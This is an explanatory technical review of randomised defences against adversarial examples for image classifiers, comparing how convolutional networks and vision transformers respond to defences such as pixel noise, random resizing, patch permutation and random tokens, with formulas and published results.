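# Why random-input defences against adversarial examples work differently on convolutional networks and transformers

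## Adversarial attacks, randomised defences and the two kinds of network

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made AlexNet, a well-known network of the time, label varied photographs as ostriches by changing them in ways a person can hardly see. Researchers then proposed many defences, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) report in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most soon turned out to be faulty.

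Randomised defences change the picture or the network at random each time a picture comes in, so the attacker never faces quite the same target twice. Some of these defences seem to work better on one of the two main kinds of image classifier than on the other. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) slide small filters over the pixels, while vision transformers (ViTs) cut the picture into squares and relate the squares to one another. This difference might affect how well a randomised defence works.

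### What the attacker may change

Szegedy and colleagues posed the attack as an optimisation problem. Let $x$ be an image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, $f$ the classifier, and $l$ a wrong class. The attacker looks for the smallest change $r$ that makes $f(x+r)=l$ and keeps every pixel of $x+r$ between 0 and 1.

Adversarial perturbations are rare, and an attacker has to search for them. On a set of handwritten digits, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise more than fifteen times as strong left the digits barely readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

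Later work mostly turned the problem round: fix a budget, then do as much damage as the budget allows. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $y$ for the correct label, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The set $S$ contains every perturbation that the rules permit. A defence that holds for one choice of $S$ may fail for another, so a claim of robustness means little until its author has stated $S$.

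Researchers usually limit the attacker in one of two ways. The more common limit allows the attacker to change every pixel, but none by more than a small amount $\epsilon$ (a bound on the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the change). A typical $\epsilon$ is 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

The other limit restricts the area of the change but not its strength, so the attacker may alter a small region in any way. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) expresses this with a binary mask, a grid of zeros and ones. The attacker's pattern replaces the image wherever the mask is 1, and the rest of the image is unchanged. The result is called an adversarial patch. This differs from an image patch, which is one of the equal squares into which a vision transformer cuts every picture. The classic example is a printed sticker described by Brown, Mané and colleagues in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). A convolutional network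 classified a photograph of a table with a banana on it as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker on the table, the network classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

### What the attacker knows

A threat model states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Knowledge makes the largest difference to random defences.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its parameters. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that this is a very strong assumption, used mainly to test a system against the worst case. With the parameters, the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss, which shows whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to increase the loss. The standard method takes many small steps along the gradient and pulls the perturbation back inside $S$ after each one.

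An attacker can prepare a transfer attack without access to the target network. The attacker builds a substitute network, runs a white-box attack on it, and submits the result to the target. This works because different networks often share weaknesses, as Szegedy and colleagues found. Attacks seem to transfer poorly between CNNs and ViTs, though. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) found that perturbations computed on ViTs lowered the accuracy of ResNets, a widely used family of CNNs, by 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points. Perturbations computed on ResNets lowered the accuracy of ViTs by at most 0.6 points. They allowed each pixel to change by only one brightness step, so larger perturbations might well transfer better.

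A query attack uses only the model's outputs. In the score-based version the attacker sees a confidence score for each class, while in the decision-based version the attacker sees only the winning label. A basic score-based attacker submits a picture, alters it slightly, submits it again, and keeps the alteration if the score of the correct class has dropped. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that query attacks could need more than 100,000 queries. By 2025 NIST put the typical figure for recent methods below 1,000. However many queries an attack needs, it relies on comparing outputs, and a defence that makes the outputs fluctuate interferes with those comparisons.

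An attacker may know about a defence without having the network's parameters. Security researchers generally assume that the method is public and that only a small, replaceable secret, such as a cipher key, is hidden. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a convincing threat model must at least allow the attacker to know the architecture and training algorithm and to query the model. Studies of query attacks often assume that the attacker knows much less. In *Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2023), the attacker sees output scores but knows neither the architecture nor the defence. A defence that succeeds against this attacker may still fail against one who knows about the randomness and can average over it.

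### How a convolutional network processes an image

To a CNN, an image is a grid of numbers, with three numbers (red, green and blue) at each position. The basic operation is the filter, a small block of learned weights. For a 3 by 3 filter on a single-colour image, the output at row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$h_{i,j} = \sum_{a=-1}^{1}\sum_{b=-1}^{1} w_{a,b}\, x_{i+a,\,j+b}$$

The network computes this sum at every position, producing a new grid called the feature map. The next layer applies its own filters to that map, and so on.

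When a 3 by 3 filter moves one pixel at a time, neighbouring windows overlap, so each pixel away from the edge falls into nine windows and any two adjacent pixels share at least one window. The network also uses the same weights at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge in one corner also responds to it in the opposite corner. When a pattern shifts in the image, the response in the feature map shifts with it.

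The receptive field of a value in a feature map is the region of the image it depends on, and this region grows with depth. A value in the first feature map depends on 3 by 3 pixels, one in the second on 5 by 5, and one in the tenth on 21 by 21. Most CNNs also shrink the grid as depth increases, which makes receptive fields grow faster. A ResNet averages its last feature map over all positions and passes the averages to a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum for each class.

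Each filter's output therefore depends on which pixels are next to each other, in the first layer and in every later one.

### How a vision transformer processes an image

The transformer was designed for text, which it processes as a sequence of tokens, vectors that stand for pieces of words. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied it to images in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, changing it as little as possible. Their model divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into 14 rows of 14 non-overlapping patches, 196 in total, each 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned matrix converts into a token of fixed length (also 768 in the "Base" version of the model). Dosovitskiy and colleagues call this step a linear embedding.

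The network then adds a position embedding to each token. This is a learned vector specific to one place in the image. The network also puts an extra token, called the class token, at the front of the sequence, which brings the length to 197 tokens. The class token corresponds to no part of the image and collects information for the final answer.

The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the Base version, and in each layer they exchange information through attention. From every token the network computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. Stacked into matrices $q$, $k$ and $v$, they give

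$$\mathrm{SA}(z) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q k^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right) v$$

Here $z$ is the sequence of tokens and $D_h$ is the length of a query or key vector. The product $qk^{\top}$ contains one number for each pair of tokens, which measures how well the query of one matches the key of the other. Dividing by $\sqrt{D_h}$ keeps these numbers in a moderate range. The softmax function turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1, and each token's new content is the average of all the values, weighted by the token's row. Several such operations, called heads, run in parallel, and a small network then processes each token separately. After the last layer, a classifier produces the answer from the class token.

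In a transformer, any token can draw on any other from the first layer onward, whereas a CNN's receptive field grows layer by layer. The attention formula also doesn't use a token's position, so reordering the tokens reorders the outputs without otherwise changing them. Apart from the contents of each patch, the position embeddings are the network's only source of information about how the image fits together.

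Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested how much position embeddings contribute by training a model without them, in effect on an unordered set of squares, and comparing it with the normal model on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. In a quick test with five labelled examples per class, accuracy was 61.4% without position embeddings and 64.2% with them. The loss is modest, but a model trained without positions is in a different situation from one that has learned to use them and then receives wrong ones.

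The difference that matters most for random defences is that a standard CNN needs a full grid, while attention accepts a sequence of any length. Many CNNs can process a larger or smaller rectangle, but no standard CNN can process a rectangle with a hole in it. A defender who removes a square has to fill the gap, with grey for instance, and the filters then process the grey as part of the picture. With a ViT, the defender can leave out 20 of the 196 tokens and run the rest through the same formula.

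The difference between convolutional networks and transformers is not absolute, however. Gu and colleagues could not directly apply random patch dropping to the Swin Transformer, because this variant shifts and merges neighbouring groups of tokens and so needs an intact grid.

### Randomised defences and how to score them

A randomised defence makes new random changes to the input or the model at each query. The defender may add faint noise to the pixels, resize the picture and pad its edges, alter the values inside the network, or drop and shuffle image patches. The method can be public, but each draw stays secret. Carlini and colleagues accept this as a legitimate secret because the defender replaces it every time. *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses such a threat model, in which the attacker can see the architecture and weights but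 not the seeds, the numbers from which a computer generates its random draws.

Randomness complicates the question of when an attack has succeeded. The same picture may get the right label on one query and a wrong one on the next, and this happens to some untouched pictures as well. A single wrong answer therefore proves little about the attacker's perturbation. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, define success through the expected output instead. A perturbed image $x'$ counts as adversarial if

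$$\arg\max \mathbb{E}[f_{\mathrm{rand}}(x')] \neq y$$

An attack succeeds if a wrong class has the highest score when averaged over the defence's random draws. Nguyen and colleagues also describe this as fooling the model in the majority of its runs. The two standards usually agree, but they can differ. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one scores 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10 on three equally likely draws. It has the higher score on two of the draws, but its average is only 0.40, so the majority prediction is right and the expected prediction is wrong.

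Both standards are too lenient for some uses. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who submits the same picture repeatedly and needs only one mistake. If the model is right with probability $p$ on each try, it is right on all $N$ tries with probability $p^N$. A model that is right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of being right on all ten of ten tries. This is the relevant measure when one false acceptance does the damage, as at a face-recognition gate. The expected or majority prediction is more useful for comparing architectures, since it separates the effect of the perturbation from the defence's noise.

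Three measures recur in this literature. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that a model classifies correctly, averaged over the random draws as well as the images if the model is randomised. It belongs in every evaluation because a defence can always gain protection by scrambling images until the network is useless. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack failure rate is the share of test images on which the attack finds no successful perturbation within its budget.

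Robust accuracy and attack failure rate are easy to confuse. If the attack is run only on images that the model classified correctly, robust accuracy over the full test set equals clean accuracy multiplied by the attack failure rate. For example, a clean accuracy of 80% and an attack failure rate of 50% give a robust accuracy of 40%. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy when both are measured on the same images. Gu and colleagues use both names for the same figure, which is why their "robust accuracy" is sometimes higher than their clean accuracy, and their figures are best read as attack failure rates.

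A failure rate also depends on how long the attacker keeps trying. The main test in the same study was Square Attack, a score-based query attack that alters square regions at random positions, and it ran for at most 100 iterations. An attacker who ran more iterations would presumably fail less often, so a high failure rate in this test probably overstates how well a defence works.

Without any defence, the two kinds of network are about equally vulnerable in that test. Square Attack failed on 0.7% of images against a ResNet-50 and on 1.2% against a small ViT. Gu and colleagues found that shuffling image patches protected vision transformers but did not work well on a ResNet. This difference is surprising, because one would expect random changes to disturb the attacker's comparisons whichever network produces the scores.

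## The view that token inputs give transformers a defence of their own

One explanation is that random defences protect transformers better because some of the best ones exist only for transformers. A transformer accepts a list of tokens instead of a full grid, so the defender can randomly remove some tokens or swap their position embeddings, as well as adding noise to the image or resizing it. Gu and colleagues made the main case for this explanation in 2023.

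### Additive and non-additive randomness

Gu and colleagues classify random defences by how they change values and by whether they randomise the input or the model. Additive defences add small random numbers to existing values, while non-additive defences change the values in some other way.

Three of the four combinations were already in use. Small noise defence adds faint random noise to the pixels, which is additive randomness in the input. Parametric noise injection adds noise to the weights or to the activations (the values that each layer passes to the next), which is additive randomness in the model. Random resizing and padding shrinks the picture by a random amount and fills the rest of the frame, which is non-additive randomness in the input. According to Gu and colleagues, nobody had yet tried the fourth combination, non-additive randomness in the model, against query attacks.

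They had a reason to expect more from it. If a layer computes $wx+b$ and the defender adds noise $\eta$ to the weights, the result is

$$(w+\eta)x+b = (wx+b)+\eta x$$

With additive noise, the next layer receives its usual input plus some noise, and noise on the weights has the same effect as noise on a later layer's input. Non-additive randomness changes the function the network computes. A perturbation that works against one version may have no effect on the version used for the next query, so Gu and colleagues expect the attacker's search to become almost a random walk.

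The argument is plausible but loose. Additive noise also produces a slightly different function on every draw, so the type of randomness alone cannot settle the matter. The outcome depends on how far the scores move compared with the changes the attacker is trying to detect, which has to be measured by experiment.

### Three ways to randomise a transformer

Patch permutation disturbs the information about where each patch of the image belongs. Normally, patch $i$ enters the network as $E(x_i)+p_i$, where $E(x_i)$ is the linear embedding of its pixels and $p_i$ is its position embedding. At each query, the defender picks some patches at random and randomly shuffles their position embeddings among them, so patch $i$ may enter as $E(x_i)+p_j$. The shuffle happens once, before the first attention layer, because that is where the position embeddings are added.

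Gu and colleagues shuffled between 1% and 10% of the patches. In a standard model with 196 patches, that is about 2 to 20, so most of the picture stays in place. Even so, there are 196 × 195 / 2 = 19,110 ways to swap just two patches.

Patch dropping removes each patch with a fixed probability, again between 1% and 10%. The patch's token is left out of the sequence in all later layers, whereas dropout, a common training technique, sets random values to zero but keeps their slots. The softmax runs over the remaining tokens, so their attention weights still add up to 1. Dropping patches also saves computation, because a sequence that is 10% shorter needs about 19% fewer comparisons between tokens.

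The remaining method, which Gu and colleagues call patch attention perturbation, keeps every token in its place and disturbs the attention weights. The weight between two tokens depends on the product of a query and a key, $q \cdot k = \sum_d q_d k_d$. The defender drops each dimension $d$ with probability $\alpha$, from queries and keys alike, and sums over the rest. On average the shortened sum equals $(1-\alpha)\,q \cdot k$, and its variance is

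$$\alpha(1-\alpha)\sum_d q_d^2 k_d^2$$

For the small values of $\alpha$ that a defender would use, increasing $\alpha$ increases the disturbance. The effect is largest for pairs of tokens whose match depends on a few large terms. The value vectors stay complete.

All three methods work on a network that someone has already trained, with no further training.

### Why moving patches is the same as moving position embeddings

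Gu and colleagues describe patch permutation as a change to the position embeddings, but also say that it is equivalent to moving the patches. The two are equivalent because reordering the tokens only reorders the outputs of attention, a property called permutation equivariance. *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models* (2025) and *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) both prove this in a few lines.

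Let $X$ be a matrix with one token per row. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere. Then $PX$ has the same rows as $X$ in a new order, and the transpose $P^\top$ restores the old order, so $P^\top P = I$. Write the matching scores between tokens as

$$S = \frac{(XW_q)(XW_k)^\top}{\sqrt{D}}$$

so that $\mathrm{Attn}(X)=\mathrm{softmax}(S)\,XW_v$. If $PX$ replaces $X$, the scores become $PSP^\top$. These are the same numbers, with the rows and the columns both in the new order. The softmax treats each row separately, and reordering the entries of a row only reorders the weights that come out, so $\mathrm{softmax}(PSP^\top)=P\,\mathrm{softmax}(S)\,P^\top$. Therefore

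$$\mathrm{Attn}(PX) = P\,\mathrm{softmax}(S)\,P^\top P\,XW_v = P\,\mathrm{softmax}(S)\,XW_v = P\,\mathrm{Attn}(X)$$

The other parts of a standard transformer layer process each token separately, so the property holds for the whole stack of layers $F$, meaning that $F(PX)=P\,F(X)$.

Now add the positions. Let $E$ contain the patch embeddings and $p$ the position embeddings, with the class token at the front of the list, where $P$ leaves it. Moving the patches while the position embeddings stay put gives the input $PE+p$. Because $PP^\top = I$ as well,

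$$F(PE+p) = F\big(P(E+P^\top p)\big) = P\,F(E+P^\top p)$$

On the right-hand side, the patches are in their original order and the position embeddings are shuffled in reverse. The $P$ in front only reorders the outputs and doesn't affect the class token. The network takes its answer from that token, so shuffling the patches gives the same scores as applying the reverse shuffle to the position embeddings. A uniformly random shuffle is as likely as its reverse, so randomly shuffling either one is the same defence.

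The proof shows that patch permutation depends entirely on the position embeddings. A transformer without them, like the one that Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained for comparison, would return the same scores after every shuffle, so the attacker would face no randomness. The protection must come from giving a network wrong positions after it has learned to rely on correct ones.

The evidence for this view also doesn't clearly separate defences that depend on the transformer from those that a CNN could use. A defender could cut up the picture and shuffle the pieces before either kind of network receives it, which is a form of non-additive input randomness. Dropping tokens or query and key dimensions is more closely tied to the transformer, but a defender could also randomly leave out some of the channels that a CNN's filters sum over. The comparison by Gu and colleagues includes no such defence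 for a CNN.

### Results against Square Attack

Gu and colleagues measured the clean accuracy of networks trained on ImageNet, using the whole validation set. They then ran Square Attack on 1,000 of those images for at most 100 iterations. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or nearly 8 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack failure rate, both in percent.

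| Defence | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | ViT-tiny | ViT-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.55 / 0.0 | 75.86 / 0.7 | 75.48 / 0.9 | 81.40 / 1.2 |
| Noise on pixels | 69.21 / 43.1 | 75.79 / 36.2 | 75.18 / 41.1 | 81.38 / 72.0 |
| Noise on activations | 69.45 / 38.0 | 75.84 / 32.3 | 74.81 / 72.2 | 81.40 / 33.5 |
| Random resizing and padding | 69.35 / 68.3 | 75.22 / 78.5 | 74.19 / 63.2 | 80.97 / 89.5 |
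| Patch dropping | – | – | 75.09 / 70.0 | 81.39 / 90.6 |
| Query and key dropping | – | – | 74.55 / 72.1 | 80.98 / 95.4 |
| Patch permutation | – | – | 75.48 / 64.2 | 81.40 / 92.6 |

The results for ViT-small are the strongest evidence for the token view. Patch permutation raised the attack failure rate from 1.2% to 92.6%. Clean accuracy stayed at 81.40%, unchanged to two decimal places, which suggests that the defence was shuffling very few patches. After Gu and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-small with their randomness switched on, the failure rate reached 98.4% at the same clean accuracy. Using all three methods together gave roughly the average of their separate effects.

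Their methods also gave the best trade-off between clean accuracy and protection on larger ViTs and other transformer designs. They did so against two decision-based attacks, HopSkipJump and GeoDA, as well, but protection was much lower. Gu and colleagues' poster for the paper plots all six defences. Across them, HopSkipJump fails roughly 30% to 60% of the time and GeoDA 50% to 60%, compared with 90% or more for Square Attack. The 92.6% figure therefore applies to one attack rather than to query attacks in general.

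### How much of the advantage comes from tokens

The headline comparison is between the best ResNet result, a 78.5% failure rate for ResNet50 with random resizing and padding, and the 92.6% failure rate of ViT-small with patch permutation. But ViT-small reaches 89.5% with random resizing and padding. Changing the network while keeping the same generic defence therefore accounts for 11.0 points of the 14.1-point gap, and replacing that defence with a token-specific one adds only 3.1.

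With 1,000 test images, a rate near 90% varies by about one point in either direction by chance. The 3.1-point difference is probably real, but patch dropping's 1.1-point lead over random resizing may be due to chance.

This calculation is a little unfair to the token methods, because resizing lowered ViT-small's clean accuracy by 0.43 points and permutation didn't lower it at all. It is better to compare defences at equal clean accuracy. Query and key dropping leaves ViT-small at 80.98% and random resizing leaves it at 80.97%, but their failure rates are 95.4% and 89.5%. This 5.9-point gap is the best evidence in the table that working inside the transformer improves the defence.

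On ViT-tiny that advantage disappears. Query and key dropping reaches a failure rate of 72.1% with a clean accuracy of 74.55%, while plain noise on the activations reaches 72.2% with a slightly higher clean accuracy of 74.81%. The same type of noise reaches only 33.5% on ViT-small, but it did not reduce clean accuracy there, so it was probably too weak to have much effect. Each entry in the table shows a defence at one strength, and entries that lose different amounts of clean accuracy are hard to compare.

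The order of the architectures also reverses among the smallest models. With random resizing, ResNet18 has a failure rate of 68.3% and ViT-tiny only 63.2%. Patch permutation brings ViT-tiny to 64.2%, still below ResNet18. If token inputs protected a network by themselves, they should help a small transformer as well as a larger one. The models also differ in size, clean accuracy and training, any of which could contribute to the gaps.

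Other studies have found that transformers often do better under random noise unrelated to tokens. Nguyen and colleagues adjusted the noise so that each network lost about 2% of clean accuracy on ImageNet, then ran Square Attack for 10,000 queries. With noise added to a hidden layer's activations, a ResNet50 kept a robust accuracy of 41.5% and a ViT kept 62.9%, although the undefended ResNet50 was slightly more accurate than the undefended ViT, at 80.37% against 79.15%. DeiT, a transformer trained more data-efficiently, kept 69.0%, while VGG19, an older CNN, kept only 22.2%.

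The pattern has exceptions. Nguyen and colleagues also tested SignHunt, another score-based attack, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. VGG19's best robust accuracy there was 46.9%, higher than the ViT's 43.8%.

A more recent comparison is similarly mixed. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, tested a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, allowing attacks up to 1,000 queries and changes of up to 0.05 per pixel. With noise on the pixels, a gradient-estimating attack called Bandit succeeded on 45.56% of images against the ResNet and 25.13% against the ViT. Part of this gap existed without any defence, when the success rates were 87.05% and 76.46%. With noise on the output scores instead, the SignHunt attack succeeded more often against the ViT (81.44%) than against the ResNet (69.47%).

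Despite these results, the way a transformer cuts an image into patches could still make a generic defence more effective. *MOAT* (2026), which deals with attacks that make transformers waste computation, gives a possible mechanism. An attacker fits a perturbation to particular patches, and random resizing changes which pixels fall into which patch. Suppose the defender shrinks a 224-pixel picture to 208 pixels and randomly pads it back to 224. A pixel in column 100, which starts in the seventh column of patches, ends up between columns 93 and 109, in either the sixth or the seventh column of patches. A CNN has no such fixed cuts. However, *MOAT* offers this as a reason for a design choice, not as a measured difference between architectures.

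The most direct test would be to run patch permutation on both kinds of network. Gu and colleagues tried it on a ResNet, but report only that it "does not work well", without giving the clean accuracy, the failure rate or the share of patches shuffled. Shuffling may have ruined the ResNet's clean accuracy before it gave any useful protection, or it may have left accuracy intact and failed to stop the attack. Their conjecture that the relevant pattern in a patch is local fits the second outcome better, since a pattern that works anywhere would survive being moved.

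The 92.6% comes from an attack that is weak by current standards. It ran for 100 iterations with a perturbation limit of 0.03, whereas Square Attack in *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) had 2,500 queries and a limit of 0.05. Gu and colleagues also argue that an attacker who averages over the randomness would do badly, because the network is highly non-linear and averaging uses many queries, but they give no experiment to support this.

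### Random tokens inside the attention layers

Gong, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Entangled Tokens for Adversarially Robust Vision Transformer*, use the flexible length of the token list to add a token rather than remove one. Their system, ReiT, joins a random token $r$ to the real tokens $X$ inside each attention module.

In ordinary attention the softmax would make the random token compete with the real ones for weight. Gong and colleagues considered this too disruptive and too expensive, so they introduced a "local softmax". It applies the softmax only to the scores between real tokens and leaves the scores that involve the random token as they are. The module then discards the random token's own output and returns

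$$Y_{\text{out}} = Y + R, \qquad R = XW_Q\,(rW_K)^\top\, rW_V$$

where $Y$ is the output of normal attention. For each real token, the extra term is a number (how well its query matches the random key) multiplied by the random token's value vector. Every token thus receives the same random vector, scaled by a different amount.

Written this way, ReiT is less specific to tokens than its name suggests. The random token never reaches the next layer, and a defender could get the same result by computing $R$ and adding it to $Y$. In Gu and colleagues' taxonomy, this would count as additive randomness in the model, like activation noise, which also works on CNNs. Only the form of the noise, which depends on each token's query, is specific to transformers.

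ReiT also pairs its random tokens. Two independent draws may affect the network in much the same way, and then a perturbation that the attacker computes under one draw still works under the other. For each random token $r_1$, ReiT therefore computes a partner $r_2$. It adjusts $r_2$ in small steps to solve

$$\min_{r_2}\; \frac{\partial R_1}{\partial X}\,\frac{\partial R_2}{\partial X}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the extra terms that the two tokens produce. The aim is for the two tokens to push the attacker's gradient in different directions. Gong and colleagues left the gradient of $Y$ out of this calculation, because it depends on the image and would make the search for $r_2$ more expensive. The network then picks one token of the pair at random. In a model with 12 layers and 8 attention heads per layer, this gives $2^{96}$ possible combinations.

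ReiT was tested mainly against white-box attacks, which are much harder to resist than Square Attack. The main one was projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard gradient method, with 10 steps and a limit of 8/255 per pixel. A normally trained ViT-S had 96.57% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.00% under PGD. With ReiT, its accuracy under PGD was still 0.00%.

When random tokens are combined with adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples as well as, or instead of, ordinary images, the training provides nearly all of the protection. Adversarial training alone raised the accuracy of ViT-S under PGD to 51.51%, and adding ReiT's random tokens raised it to 52.86%. That 1.35-point gain is not much larger than the variation between runs, since ReiT averaged 52.74% over ten runs with a standard deviation of 1.00. On ImageNet, ReiT raised the accuracy of a small adversarially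 trained DeiT under PGD from 21.68% to 22.15% but lowered its clean accuracy from 49.63% to 48.79%.

Gong and colleagues also tested ReiT with parts removed. On CIFAR-10, the same small DeiT had 49.33% accuracy under PGD after adversarial training alone, 49.34% when single random tokens were added without partners, and 50.07% with the full method. Random tokens alone therefore did not help against this attack, and the small gain depended on choosing their partners deliberately.

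Some of ReiT's larger gains look doubtful. AutoAttack is a standard suite of four attacks that includes stronger versions of PGD, so a network should be no more accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD. The adversarially trained DeiT fits this pattern, with 49.33% accuracy under PGD and 45.54% under AutoAttack. With ReiT, accuracy is 50.07% under PGD but slightly higher, at 50.39%, under AutoAttack. The randomness probably disrupted attacks designed for networks without randomness. If so, the gain of almost 5 points under AutoAttack overstates how robust the network has become.

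An attack that averages over the random draws would be a better test. *Supplementary Material for Random Entangled Tokens for Adversarially Robust Vision Transformer* (2024) includes one, but it averaged over only two draws at each step. ReiT scored 49.87% against it with 10 steps and 49.74% with 20, compared with 49.21% and 49.13% for adversarial training alone. ReiT kept its small advantage, but with $2^{96}$ possible combinations, a two-draw attack is little guide to how ReiT would perform against one that averages over fifty.

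The supplement also reports a test with Square Attack, using up to 5,000 queries, in which the random tokens made more difference. Accuracy was 72.71% without ReiT and 79.69% with it, about one point below ReiT's clean accuracy of 80.73%. This agrees with Gu and colleagues' finding that randomness among the tokens interferes with an attacker who compares scores. It does far less against one who can compute gradients.

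### Newer defences that select tokens

Two designs from 2026 still rely on the freedom to treat tokens individually, but use it more selectively.

*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that learns which tokens to process. In each layer, a small module selects or rejects each token, and attention runs only on the selected ones. The rest skip the layer and return to their old places in the grid, so the next layer receives a complete grid. This suggests a way round the problem that patch dropping has with the Swin Transformer, whose layers need an intact grid.

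When the network processed about half its tokens, it reached 81.9% clean accuracy, against 80.9% for a comparable DeiT, with about a third less computation. Across twelve adversarial attacks and one test with random noise, Akkaya and colleagues report an average improvement of 27% over DeiT, without adversarial training. The selection isn't random after training, so some of the benefit of leaving out tokens may not come from unpredictability. How much is unclear, because the design also adds convolutions that mix information from neighbouring patches. Yes-or-no decisions about which tokens to keep can also hide useful gradients from an attacker without making the network more robust.

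*STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) confines randomness to suspicious tokens. It defends against adversarial patches, such as the "toaster" sticker. The defence compares each token's distribution of values with a reference from clean images and flags the tokens that differ most. It then applies a random sequence of transformations to them, such as shrinking their values. In most tests it altered between 2 and 8 tokens, or about 1% to 4% of the total. On a ViT-B/16, a 40 by 40 pixel adversarial patch reduced ImageNet accuracy to 3.6%, and the defence restored it to 78.8%, close to the clean accuracy of 80.5%.

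Chattopadhyay and colleagues also designed an attack against their own defence. They constrained the adversarial patch so that its tokens would not stand out, and optimised it to survive all the transformations. They report that this attack lowered accuracy by no more than 15% from the clean baseline. This is stronger evidence than an evaluation without an adaptive attack, but they give few details of the attack, and one of their tables lists an accuracy of 100.3%, so the exact figures may be unreliable. They also tested only transformers, although a defender could flag and alter suspicious regions in a CNN's feature maps in much the same way. Without that comparison, the results can't show that the defence works because of tokens.

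## The view that randomness protects any architecture by spoiling the attacker's measurements

Transformers often withstand attacks better than CNNs even when the defender only adds plain noise, which has nothing to do with tokens. This suggests a simpler explanation of random defences. A query attack compares the network's outputs, so it goes wrong whenever randomness shifts those outputs more than the attacker's changes do. On this view, architecture matters only indirectly, by affecting how much the noise shifts the output and how much noise the network tolerates before it misclassifies ordinary images.

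### How random draws corrupt a query attack

Score-based attacks usually try to lower the margin $m(x)$, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Once the margin falls below zero, the network gives a wrong label. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) divides these attacks into those that estimate the gradient of the margin and those that search at random.

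To estimate the gradient, the attacker draws a random direction $u$, moves the image a small distance $\mu$ along it, and computes

$$g(x) = \frac{m(x+\mu u)-m(x)}{\mu}\,u$$

The fraction is the slope of the margin in that direction. The attacker averages over several directions and moves the image the opposite way to reduce the margin. Bandit and NES, an older attack based on evolution strategies, both work this way.

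Random search, which Square Attack uses, needs no gradient. The attacker keeps a proposed change $s$ only if $m(x+s)-m(x)<0$.

Now suppose the defender adds fresh Gaussian noise of size $\nu$ to the pixels of every query. The two measurements contain independent draws, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and for small changes the measured slope is

$$\frac{m(x+\mu u+\nu v_1)-m(x+\nu v_2)}{\mu} \approx \nabla m\cdot u+\frac{\nu}{\mu}\,\nabla m\cdot(v_1-v_2)$$

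The first term is the slope the attacker wants, and the second is error. If the attacker probes at a distance of $\mu = 0.001$ and the defender adds noise of $\nu = 0.01$, the error is typically about 14 times as large as the slope, because $\nu/\mu$ is 10 and the difference between two independent draws contributes a factor of $\sqrt{2}$.

*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) illustrates this with a function of one variable. The attacker wants to estimate the function's slope from its values at 1.000 and 1.001, but the noise is +0.08 on the first query and −0.03 on the second, so the attacker receives the values at 1.080 and 0.971. If the true slope is 1, the attacker's estimate is −0.109/0.001 = −109.

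In random search, this error can flip the sign of the measured difference between two queries, so the attacker keeps a change that hurts the attack or discards one that helps. This depends on the noise being drawn independently for each query. The same noise on both queries would shift both measurements by nearly the same amount and mostly cancel out.

An attacker can respond by probing at a larger distance. Qin and colleagues found that noise of 0.01 gave almost no protection against NES on CIFAR-10 when the attack also probed at a distance of 0.01. But larger probes are less accurate, because the margin does not change linearly over longer distances. On ImageNet, increasing the probe distance from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the failure rate from about 5% to 22.8% for NES and 25.7% for Bandit.

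### Small noise on the pixels

Faint noise hurts an attacker much more than an ordinary user. The user only needs the right label, and most photographs are far enough from the boundary between two classes that faint noise doesn't change it. Byun and colleagues tested noise of 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness steps, on CIFAR-10. It changed the label of 2.1% of clean images, but it changed the label on about 25% of queries during decision-based attacks, which keep the image close to a boundary.

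On ImageNet, the same noise lowered the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.13% to 75.47%. It also cut the average success rate of six query attacks, each allowed up to 20,000 queries per image, from 87.9% to 10.0%.

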